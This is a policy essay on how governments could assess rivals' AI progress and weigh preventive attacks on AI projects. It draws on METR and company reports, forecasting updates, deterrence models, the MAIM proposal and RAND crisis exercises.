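Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Foreign governments could not test them. To learn about such models, a government needs spies, stolen files or a company willing to talk.

Even stolen files might not have shown a rival how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's work, because the company itself was unsure. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less sure in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also found it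 plausible that the true figure was above two. METR later concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

A spy who intercepted only Anthropic's staff polls would probably have greatly overestimated the company's progress. In informal polls and interviews, employees using its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR estimated that the company's overall pace had only about doubled. Both figures could be right, since people may finish their own tasks much faster and still have to wait for experiments.

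METR had better access than a spy could reasonably expect. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They still would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and their view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as they received more detailed information. So secrecy is only one limit on $q$. Even the people running a project may not be able to tell how fast it is moving, and then spying on them would not reveal it.

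The public learned less than METR did, because METR had agreed to let Anthropic remove confidential information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could have helped other developers go faster. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Even Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is very worried about the pace of progress, wants much more and better evidence.

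The findings also took time to come out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later, when Anthropic had finished training two more models. If METR is right about the pace of progress, the company had advanced about as far in those 16 weeks as it used to in 32.

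### Tests that stop working

Even if the leader could test her rival's best model, she would have to choose a test, and one that gave reassuring results might soon stop doing so. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions. A leader who had concluded from the March result that AI was years away from solving such puzzles would have been proved wrong within six months.

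On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when running with additional software features that OpenAI had designed. A government that obtained a rival's model without the software its makers use could therefore seriously underestimate what the model can do.

METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", has become least reliable for the strongest models, which a worried government would most want to assess. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. For several years this length doubled every few months. By May 2026 the strongest model had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that measurements above that were unreliable because it had too few long tasks.

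The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone tracking the time horizon could mistake a rise through the easier range for faster progress.

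In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. The new results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some tasks, but that models were weaker where they needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

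Judgment matters in ordinary work too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Naam makes the strongest case that the usual tests overstate progress. He calculates from data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

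How reassuring the 33-fold gap is depends on how fast real performance grows. The gap is about five doublings, so if real performance also doubled every four months, it would reach today's estimates in less than two years. Naam thinks it is growing much more slowly. His figure for OpenAI includes an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, though he says no plausible adjustment changes his conclusions much.

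A test that overstates what a rival's AI can do raises the leader's risk of a false alarm, and one that leaves out unreleased models or the rival's own software raises her risk of missing a dangerous project. A single test can have both flaws. If she lowers the score that triggers an alarm, she will miss fewer dangerous projects but attack more harmless ones.

### AI that does AI research

A rival might get far ahead if its AI could do most of the work of building better AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Both companies now publish measures of it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, so outsiders can't easily check them.

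OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that its AI agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run them. OpenAI stresses that people remain central to the research. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that staff still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI cautions that employees may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

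Estimates of how much progress has accelerated depend heavily on whose models they cover:

| Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, before and after October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI's models since August 2025, against Epoch's trend since late 2024 | about 1.2 times |

The first two figures are METR's, and the second comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The third figure is the 16.4 points a year that OpenAI reports on its internal version of Epoch's index, divided by Epoch's own estimate of 14. A government that had penetrated OpenAI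 but not Anthropic would have been much less alarmed by American AI.

These measures differ in what they imply about whether a lead would last. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a small lead may grow into a large one if AI speeds up research most at the company that already has the best AI. Anthropic's statement in August that its pace had not yet doubled was some evidence against a runaway lead, but METR's later estimate weakened that evidence. OpenAI's smaller gain suggests that such a lead is still far from automatic. Naam also thinks that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

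Anthropic's reason for censoring METR's report suggests that part of its lead is knowledge that others could copy. If so, spies might reduce a rival's lead as well as measure it. A government could also check how quickly models that anyone can download catch up with the best commercial ones. If they catch up quickly, a lead in released products doesn't last, but a company might have a much longer lead in models it hasn't released.

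Patell and Guest write that an adversary of the United States may doubt that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it wants to use one to threaten other countries' survival. Test scores bear mainly on the second doubt. Excellent research by a model doesn't show that it could find every submarine or stop every missile, and its scores are not evidence of what its owner's government intends. A leader could therefore know exactly what her rival's best model can do and still be unsure whether the project is decisive.

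### Forecasts that disagree and change quickly

Forecasters reach very different conclusions from the same evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

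In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, got much later dates. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

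Part of the gap comes from these definitions, since a company could prefer AI researchers to human ones years before AI was better than most lawyers and accountants. But definitions alone are unlikely to explain a difference of 23 years. The panel also answered before METR's report appeared, and the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Not everyone who worries about AI shares the AI Futures Project's view. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at under 50%.

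The forecasts can also change within months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the three forecasters had hardly changed their forecasts and felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR's report appeared, and they moved their forecast for the superhuman researcher into 2027. Until then, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

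Forecasters rightly revise their dates when they get new evidence, so a leader who relies on them may see her deadline move by a year between briefings. In the earlier example from Bas and Coe's model, the leader attacked once the annual chance of a shift in power passed 11%. If she equates these milestones with a shift in power, that chance is well below 11% on the panel's dates and far above it on the AI Futures Project's dates.

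### Gradual and rapid progress

A useful test for an AI policy, suggested in *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), is whether the evidence that would change policymakers' minds is likely to arrive before the risks or benefits are locked in. The answer depends heavily on how AI progress unfolds.

Suppose a company builds a new generation of AI every six months, and a foreign government learns about each one three months late. The government is never more than one generation behind. If the danger grows a little with each generation, the government gets several warnings and has time to check them.

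Now suppose that each generation speeds up research so much that the next takes half as long. If the first generation takes twelve months, the second takes six, the third takes three, and the company finishes the fifth after about 23 months. At that point the government, whose information is still three months old, knows only of the first two. If the fifth generation is decisive, the government gets proof of that after more than 26 months, by which time the project may have become impossible to stop.

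In practice, the time needed for each advance probably would not keep halving, because researchers would run short of computing power, data or time for experiments. METR saw no evidence that such limits would significantly slow Anthropic in the next twelve months, but it was not confident that it had found them all. Anthropic's AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though METR was told of signs that this might change soon.

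A leader who doesn't know which kind of progress to expect might be tempted to average the two. This would be a mistake, because $h$ is the chance that a *decisive* project gets out of reach, and rapid projects are probably more likely to be decisive. Gradual progress gives competitors time to copy each advance, while rapid progress can turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Let $f$ be the chance of rapid progress, $p_r$ and $p_g$ the chances that a rapid or a gradual project is decisive, and $h_r$ and $h_g$ the chances that each gets out of reach if it is decisive. Then

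$$h = \frac{f\,p_r h_r + (1-f)\,p_g h_g}{f\,p_r + (1-f)\,p_g}.$$

If the two kinds of progress are equally likely but a rapid project is five times as likely to be decisive, $h_r$ gets five-sixths of the weight instead of half. A leader could therefore be wrong to wait even if she correctly believes that most AI projects would leave her plenty of time, because the few decisive ones would not.

Mueller and Fearon expect a delay between the arrival of AGI and its military use, and this delay would lower $h_r$. If the rival has to build new weapons, the leader may see the factories and the tests. This would help her less if the rival's advantage came from cyberattacks, which need no new factories.

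She could also treat the acceleration itself as the warning instead of waiting for proof, but she would then be acting earlier on weaker evidence. A leader who had decided to attack once a rival's pace of progress doubled might have given the order in November 2026, when OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Early signs are better used to trigger steps that she can reverse. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that national security leaders should be ready to adapt their plans to sudden events, since nobody can know exactly how AI will develop.

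Better reporting could reveal some of the evidence sooner. OpenAI wants the law to require AI laboratories to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access much like an employee's. Foreign governments would also read the published results. But companies still decide how much access METR gets, and a secret military project would publish nothing.

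## Expert analyses and exercises on attacking AI projects

With only indirect signs of a rival's progress to go on, a leader will act on what she believes about the project. Burdette and Demelash try to work out which beliefs would lead her to attack. They take rapid progress towards AGI as given and study its politics. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder, quotes the four variables they use:

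- the characteristics of the shift in power that leaders expect;
- how well different preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

The two-period model covers the first three with $L$, $h$, $s$ and $C$. The fourth shows that $L$ depends on who the rival is. Canada would lose relative power if the United States built AGI, but it would have much less reason than China to expect ruin.

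Burdette and Demelash think leaders might gamble on war only if they believed that a rival's AGI would shift power decisively and permanently, that the rival was committed to destroying them, that force could prevent this, and that they could avoid a general war that would destroy them anyway.

A leader can be more or less confident in each of these beliefs. Let $L$ be 1,000 and $C$ be 100, and suppose that a general war would be as bad as the rival's victory. If she doubts only the shift in power, attacking now is better than never attacking as long as the chance of that shift is above 10%. If she is equally unsure of all four beliefs, and they are independent, she needs to be about 72% confident in each. At 70%, the attack would prevent an expected loss of 343 but cause an expected loss of 400.

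Several moderate doubts can restrain a leader more than one large doubt about what AGI can do. This is a stronger reason to expect delay than the speculative nature of AGI alone, and it fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that war is unlikely in absolute terms. But a leader could still decide to attack without any new evidence about AGI if advisers persuaded her that the attack would work and the war would stay small.

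Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets it first. Clark explains that slow adoption would lower the risk because other states would have time to catch up. He sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because convincing leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may make an attack more likely, but keeping quiet leaves leaders unprepared.

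The dilemma is less severe if advisers also explain the harm an attack would cause and how little it might achieve. In the example above, a leader who learns only that AGI could be decisive moves towards attacking, but may move away from it after also learning that the attack has a 30% chance of starting a general war. Advisers also can't keep a leader's estimate low for long by staying silent, since AI companies advertise the power of their own products.

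### Attacking to preserve a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash judge that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Their working paper compares the chances of preventive *war*, while the version RAND published, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that war is unlikely and that preventive *attacks* are more likely in defence of a monopoly. The published wording leaves more room for attacks that don't grow into wars, so a low probability of war does not imply a low probability of sabotage.

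A monopolist knows better what AGI can do and may also be better protected against retaliation. A state that is behind has more to fear but may be unable to do much about it.

For example, suppose a state would lose 100 by attacking its rival's project. A state without AGI might lose 1,000 if the project were decisive, and put the chance of that at 30% and the chance that an attack would succeed at 30%. Attacking would then prevent an expected loss of 90, which is less than the 100 it would lose by attacking. A monopolist might lose only 400 if its rival caught up, but be 90% sure that the project would let the rival do so and have a 50% chance of stopping it. Its attack would prevent an expected loss of 180. The monopolist also has little to learn by waiting. By the formula for the two-period model, it should wait only if the chance that the rival's project gets out of reach is below 11%.

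These numbers may understate the monopolist's fear of retaliation. If its attack carried a 10% chance of a nuclear war costing 1,000, the expected cost would rise from 100 to 200, and it should hold back. American leaders held back before 1949, even though they had a monopoly on a proven weapon, the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate with one. A state with an AGI monopoly would probably face an opponent with a large nuclear arsenal.

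The comparison also assumes that a state knows when it has a monopoly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the future into four phases. In the first, the United States and China are both pursuing AGI; in the second, one is close to it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do. Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI doesn't arrive at a single, observable moment. A government could then attack to protect a monopoly it thinks it still has, after its rival has already developed AGI.

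### What AGI could win against a nuclear power

Whether a rival's AGI would justify an attack depends on what its owner could do with it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI would let its owner do much against a nuclear-armed equal, because nuclear deterrence rests on the *second strike*, the ability to retaliate after an attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* whether AGI could break this system, under which each superpower expected to be destroyed if it attacked the other.

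An attacker would need to be extremely reliable to eliminate a defender's ability to launch a second strike. If the defender has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, the attacker destroys all ten only 60% of the time. At 99% each, the attacker still misses at least one submarine about 10% of the time. One submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

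Randomness gives the defender further protection. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* describes how opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so that even a perfect intelligence can lose. If a submarine chooses one of ten patrol areas at random and the attacker can search only one, the attacker has a 10% chance of finding it, even with an AGI's help, because a random choice has no pattern to deduce.

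But AGI might provide more than better planning. If it also designed sensors that let the attacker search nine of the ten areas, the submarine would escape only 10% of the time. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest if the AGI only improves planning for existing equipment. New equipment takes time to deploy, and a threatened state could use that time to add decoys or missiles, a step that would be easier to reverse than a war.

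Stokes thinks building AGI does not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance, because the state must use it for valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which could sometimes be unworkable. He also lists large-scale loss of control as one of five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China, so the first state to build AGI may harm itself.

This makes $p$ a product of several chances. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI, a 30% chance of turning it into great military power if it does, and a 20% chance that this power would overcome a nuclear deterrent. The chance that its project is decisive is then only 3.6%, even though the rival will probably build AGI. With $L = 1{,}000$, $C = 100$ and $s = 0.6$, an attack is worthwhile only if $p$ is at least 17%, so the leader should hold back. At $L = 10{,}000$ the threshold falls to 1.7%,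 so Fearon's argument would remove the case for attack only if it brought $p$ below that.

Fearon is more worried that AGI will let individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or subvert a society from within. Attacking one rival's project would be a poor defence against these threats, because it would remove only one source of the technology and could set back a government that also has reason to keep it from terrorists.

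### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that a disarming first strike with the help of AGI may be a fantasy, but that a government that fears one may still attack to prevent it. Brundage similarly warns that a state may feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

This is a good reply to anyone who uses Fearon's argument as a forecast, but a weaker reply to the argument itself, because leaders can be wrong in either direction. A leader who underestimates AGI will not attack a decisive project, and a rival that wants to avoid an attack has an incentive to encourage her doubts. Mueller's view that leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks also depends on perception, because an overconfident leader takes the risk without knowing how large it is.

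If a rival's beliefs decide whether it attacks, a government can try to prevent attacks on its own AI projects by changing what the rival expects. Mueller sorts the methods into three groups: protecting the project by hardening or hiding its sites, threatening to punish an attacker, and offering rewards for restraint, such as transparency or a share in the technology.

In the example with $p = 0.3$, $L = 1{,}000$, $s = 0.6$ and $C = 100$, an attack now prevents an expected loss of 180 at a cost of 100. The table shows what change would make it better for the would-be attacker never to attack.

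| Method | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Protection | The attack's chance of success falls from 60% to below 33% |
| Punishment | The expected cost of attacking rises from 100 to above 180 |
| Reward | The attacker would forfeit benefits worth more than 80 |

Each method of preventing an attack has a weakness. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, but these take time to build, and a rival that sees the work begin may attack before it is finished. Punishment works poorly against covert attacks, as Mueller points out, because the victim may not know whom to punish. If the victim could identify the attacker only half the time, it would have to threaten a loss of 160 to raise the attacker's expected loss by 80. Transparency can reassure a rival that the project is harmless, but it may also show the rival where to attack.

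Rewards don't require anyone to settle whether AGI would be decisive. A rival that would share in the gains has less to fear from the project's success and more to lose by attacking. But the commitment problem returns if the owner can stop sharing once it is strong enough.

### Whether a long wait breeds patience or miscalculation

Kreps bases the warning that prolonged uncertainty causes miscalculation on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the *security dilemma*, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe. If states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, each builds up its forces in response to the other and fears that waiting will leave it facing a stronger enemy.

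Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's plans and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The example supports her claim that uncertainty is dangerous, but it doesn't show that uncertainty leads to preventive attacks. Neither side attacked the other's nuclear programme in those years, and the United States decided against preventive war when its leaders were most alarmed. Uncertainty may cause frequent crises without making leaders willing to start a war, although each crisis is another chance for a fatal mistake.

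Besides faster and more open development, Kreps puts some hope in AGI itself. She thinks it could calm crises by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect other countries. If rival governments used comparable simulations, they might at least agree on an action's likely consequences. She acknowledges that the systems could spread the same flawed assumptions to everyone, or that an error could grow as it passed through a chain of decisions.

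Brundage objects to the speed itself. He describes companies that have shortened outside testing of new models from months to weeks or days and whose safety policies let them relax safeguards if their competitors do. He expects governments in a race to cut corners in the same way.

A shorter period of uncertainty is safer only if the race doesn't make each year much more dangerous. If the chance of a war caused by miscalculation is 2% a year, the total risk over fifteen years is 26%. If faster development ends the uncertainty after three years, the total risk is lower only if the yearly chance stays below about 9.6%, or about five times the original rate. Kreps and Brundage could agree on this calculation and still disagree about whether an open race would raise the yearly risk by more than that.

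The project's speed also affects the leader's ability to wait. If the project advances quickly, she may get better evidence sooner but have less time to act on it, so $h$ may rise even as uncertainty falls. Kreps's proposal avoids this problem only if the evidence arrives before the window to act closes, which depends more on openness than on speed. Kreps admits that a state that discloses its progress may fall behind one that hides it. She suggests small, verifiable steps that governments could take without racing, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and checking energy use.

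### The threat to sabotage a bid for dominance

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) responds to MAIM, a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, and treats it as an analogue of mutual assured destruction. But the two threats require different things of a leader.

MAIM requires a leader to attack first, to stop a rival's AI project while its danger is still in dispute, and doubt about the danger favours delay. Under mutual assured destruction, by contrast, she threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack on her country, when nobody can doubt what has happened.

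A defender of MAIM can point out that nuclear retaliation has a credibility problem too. Retaliating after the missiles land would not bring back the dead, while sabotage could stop the rival's project. A leader may therefore have a better reason to carry out MAIM's threat than the nuclear one, if she believes that the project is decisive and that she can stop it.

The IAPS review separates two conclusions that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang defend. The descriptive conclusion is that threats or acts of sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The normative conclusion is that the United States and China should slowly and safely improve their AI together, under a continued threat of sabotage, because this is probably the safest path.

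The descriptive conclusion holds only if China fears the American project, is able and willing to sabotage it, and persuades the United States to stop. Even successful sabotage might only make the United States disperse the work and continue. Someone who accepts that leaders usually wait can reject the descriptive conclusion and still accept the normative one, but would then have to make the threat more credible than it is now. That could mean persuading leaders to act on weaker evidence, and so accepting more mistaken attacks.

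Racing states also have less to fear from sabotage than the comparison with nuclear war suggests. Suppose a bid for dominance is worth 100 to a state and costs 10. Its rival has an 80% chance of detecting the bid, a 60% chance of then deciding to act, and a 70% chance of success if it acts. The rival therefore stops the bid about 34% of the time. The racing state can expect to gain about 56, so it should go ahead.

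Better detection alone wouldn't change this. Even if the rival always noticed the bid, the bid would still succeed 58% of the time because of hesitation and failed attacks. To deter the racing state at the original 80%, the rival would have to threaten an attack that did about 118 in additional damage, which is more than the bid is worth.

A threat of minor sabotage may be believable but too weak to deter a racing state. An open attack may be a strong enough threat, but it is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably also harm the rival more, and the rival's leader would be less willing to order it. MAIM needs an intermediate threat that a leader would carry out and that does more than cancel the gains from cheating. A very risk-averse racing state might give up in response to a weaker threat, but the rival can't be sure that its opponent will hesitate, and relying on that caution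 is risky when the opponent's leaders think their country's survival depends on winning.

The commitment problem weakens at least the parts of Mazarr's proposed alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that rely on mutual restraint and assurance. It affects resilience less, because a state can build resilience without trusting anyone.

### Cheap and deniable sabotage

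Most of the reasons for delay concern open war. In both the two-period model and Root's first game, there was little reason to postpone cheap sabotage. Stokes thinks cyberattacks on AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

The bias towards delay therefore seems much weaker for sabotage, at least the first time. But the risk of a single act can be misleading, because a rival that repairs the damage will continue and the attacker will have to repeat the act. If each act has a 2% chance of causing a serious conflict, twenty acts have a 33% chance of causing at least one. A leader who approves them one at a time may never consider the combined risk.

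Deniability also weakens sabotage as a deterrent. The rival may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault and learn nothing about the attacker's resolve. If the attacker hints that it was responsible to make the threat clear, it loses some of the protection that made sabotage less risky. Secret sabotage can slow a project without deterring anyone from starting one, so frequent sabotage would be poor evidence that MAIM works.

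The rival may also discover the sabotage later and misread it, because it can't easily tell whether an intruder in its systems meant to spy on them, slow them down or prepare for war. A leader who thinks she is postponing a decision about war may therefore make her rival expect one, which could commit her to a conflict. If the rival doesn't notice the sabotage and its project is delayed, she has more time to learn while an attack could still work. She can't know whether the rival will notice when she gives the order.

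### A proposal to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres

On 27 August 2026, CNAS published a report by Stokes on competition over AGI. He wants the American government to run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. The options he considers include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and, as the most dangerous last resort, bombing Chinese data centres. At an event the following week, he said agencies such as the Defense Department should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

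The report recommends preparing to decide whether to attack, but some coverage made it sound like advice to attack. TechRadar's headline has him calling for the bombing of Chinese data centres, and the article says he sees AGI as inevitable. The report assumes that AGI is close or already exists, but takes no position on whether it will emerge.

Stokes also describes Chinese policy as a messy mixture in which AGI is becoming more important but isn't the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. If so, an American leader has little reason to expect a decisive Chinese project soon. Stokes worries more about a surprise breakthrough. In that case, the United States would have the least time to check the evidence, and even a small rate of false alarms could do great harm.

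Suppose there is a 2% chance of such a breakthrough in a given year, and that American intelligence would detect a real one 80% of the time and falsely report one in 5% of the years without one. If it reports a breakthrough, the chance that the breakthrough is real is about 25%. In the standard example, a leader choosing between attacking at once and never attacking needs that chance to be at least 17%, so she would attack. If the attack also carries a 5% chance of a nuclear war as bad as losing to China, she needs 25%, and the two options are almost equally good. She would be better off with more reliable intelligence before the crisis, which supports Stokes's advice to decide early what evidence would be enough.

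William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, opposed striking data centres over how China might one day use them. He called it "the height of recklessness" and warned of a war between two nuclear powers. His objection is strongest against a preventive attack, which always relies on evidence about future use. It would be weaker if there were evidence that China was about to use AGI against the United States, but an attack would then be preemptive, not preventive.

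Data centres are already targets in wartime. Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States. Because the war had already begun, the strikes provide little evidence about whether a government would start one to stop an AI project.

Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* said Stokes's report expressed "fantasies of force". The newspaper, part of the Chinese Communist Party's press, pointed to CNAS's close links with officials and suggested that the report's ideas could later enter government policy. An editorial is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. But if they take the report as a sign of American intentions, planning for an attack could lead them to disperse or hide their projects, which would shorten the time in which the United States could attack.

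A government can reduce this problem by planning quietly. Publishing the idea may help only if the aim is to deter China. The report recommends preparing an intervention without making a clear threat that China could avoid by a specific act of restraint.

Stokes also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. Brundage thinks leading AI companies are far from able to stop capable states from stealing their work, and that states that steal it will be limited mainly by their computing power. If theft would halve an American loss of 1,000, an attack that prevented the remaining loss would have an expected benefit of 90 in the standard example, less than the loss of 100 from attacking. The leader would then have a reason to wait even if she couldn't expect to stop the project later. The plan depends on the United States having enough chips and time to use what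 it steals, and it might not have that time if China gained a decisive advantage by using AGI first.

### Riding out a rival's success

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy calls for greater resilience and for ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled forces, whose rapid evolution could lead to aggression and escalation. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or to slow it.

The strategy is attractive when the odds are in dispute. In the earlier example, a leader who thinks $p$ could lie anywhere from 5% to 50% would attack under the worst-case rule and stay at peace under the inertia rule. If better defences reduced $L$ from 1,000 to 300, the worst expected loss would be 160 from attacking and 150 from never attacking, so she would stay at peace under either rule. She would not have to choose between her advisers' estimates, even if they still disagreed about AGI.

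Resilience takes resources even if the danger never appears, and no one knows whether a defence against superintelligence is possible. A rival may also see American preparations to counter its forces as preparations to attack it, the security dilemma that Kreps describes. Measures that protect American projects without threatening Chinese ones would cause less alarm. They would also make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed, so they could restrain both governments.

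Stokes's contingency plans are partly compatible with Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, since the United States could build defences while deciding what evidence would justify an attack. The two conflict when a measure that preserves the option to attack makes the rival speed up or hide its project. A government that relied mainly on resilience would lose less by giving up that option.

### How role-players responded

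Analysts can also give people a fictional crisis and record what they decide. Rich Girven reports that his team at RAND ran 52 of these sessions over about a year, using nine different crises related to AGI. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. Each session lasted two hours and had about 13 players on average, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours.

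According to RAND, the players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. The group diagnoses the crisis, discusses options its staff has prepared and recommends a course of action to the president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a crisis exercise called Two Moonshots. The players first receive intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend \$200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI and asks for government support.

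The players questioned whether China's timetable was technically realistic and whether the American company really had AGI. They also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether getting AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. They valued information and tried to get more of it before making a judgment, as the argument for delay predicts.

Players' beliefs about the first-mover advantage strongly affected what they recommended. Those who expected such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. These beliefs also influenced how seriously players considered options that could help American AI but make relations with China less stable. This fits Burdette and Demelash's account, in which leaders who expect rapid change and a durable advantage feel the greatest pressure to attack.

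For many players, however, the alternative to waiting was to race or negotiate rather than attack. Many wanted to help American companies by investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some saw opportunities to give them government data. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to accelerate American AI or counter Chinese progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

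The order of events may have encouraged this. By the second turn, an American company claims to be ahead, so the players have less reason to attack China to avoid losing the race. Instead, they have to decide how to use and protect an American lead. The same people might have given different advice if China had announced AGI first.

In the game Intelligence Rising, players typically form four teams representing governments and technology companies in a race to advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

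Such attacks show that players can go from an AI race to war without being told to start one. But the designers created the game partly to teach people about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so players may reasonably assume that the technology will be transformative. That removes much of the doubt about AGI that would make a real leader wait. The attacks therefore give some support to the claim that leaders will act if they are convinced AGI will be transformative, but they are poor evidence of how unsure leaders would behave.

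The designers' assumptions also affect whether an attack succeeds in an exercise. People who ran Intelligence Rising noticed that disruptions to the chip supply caused instability and slowed AI development but didn't stop it. This is plausible, and it suggests that an attack may delay a rival less than its planners hope. But the designers helped write the rules, so the result reflects their expectations about technology as well as the players' choices.

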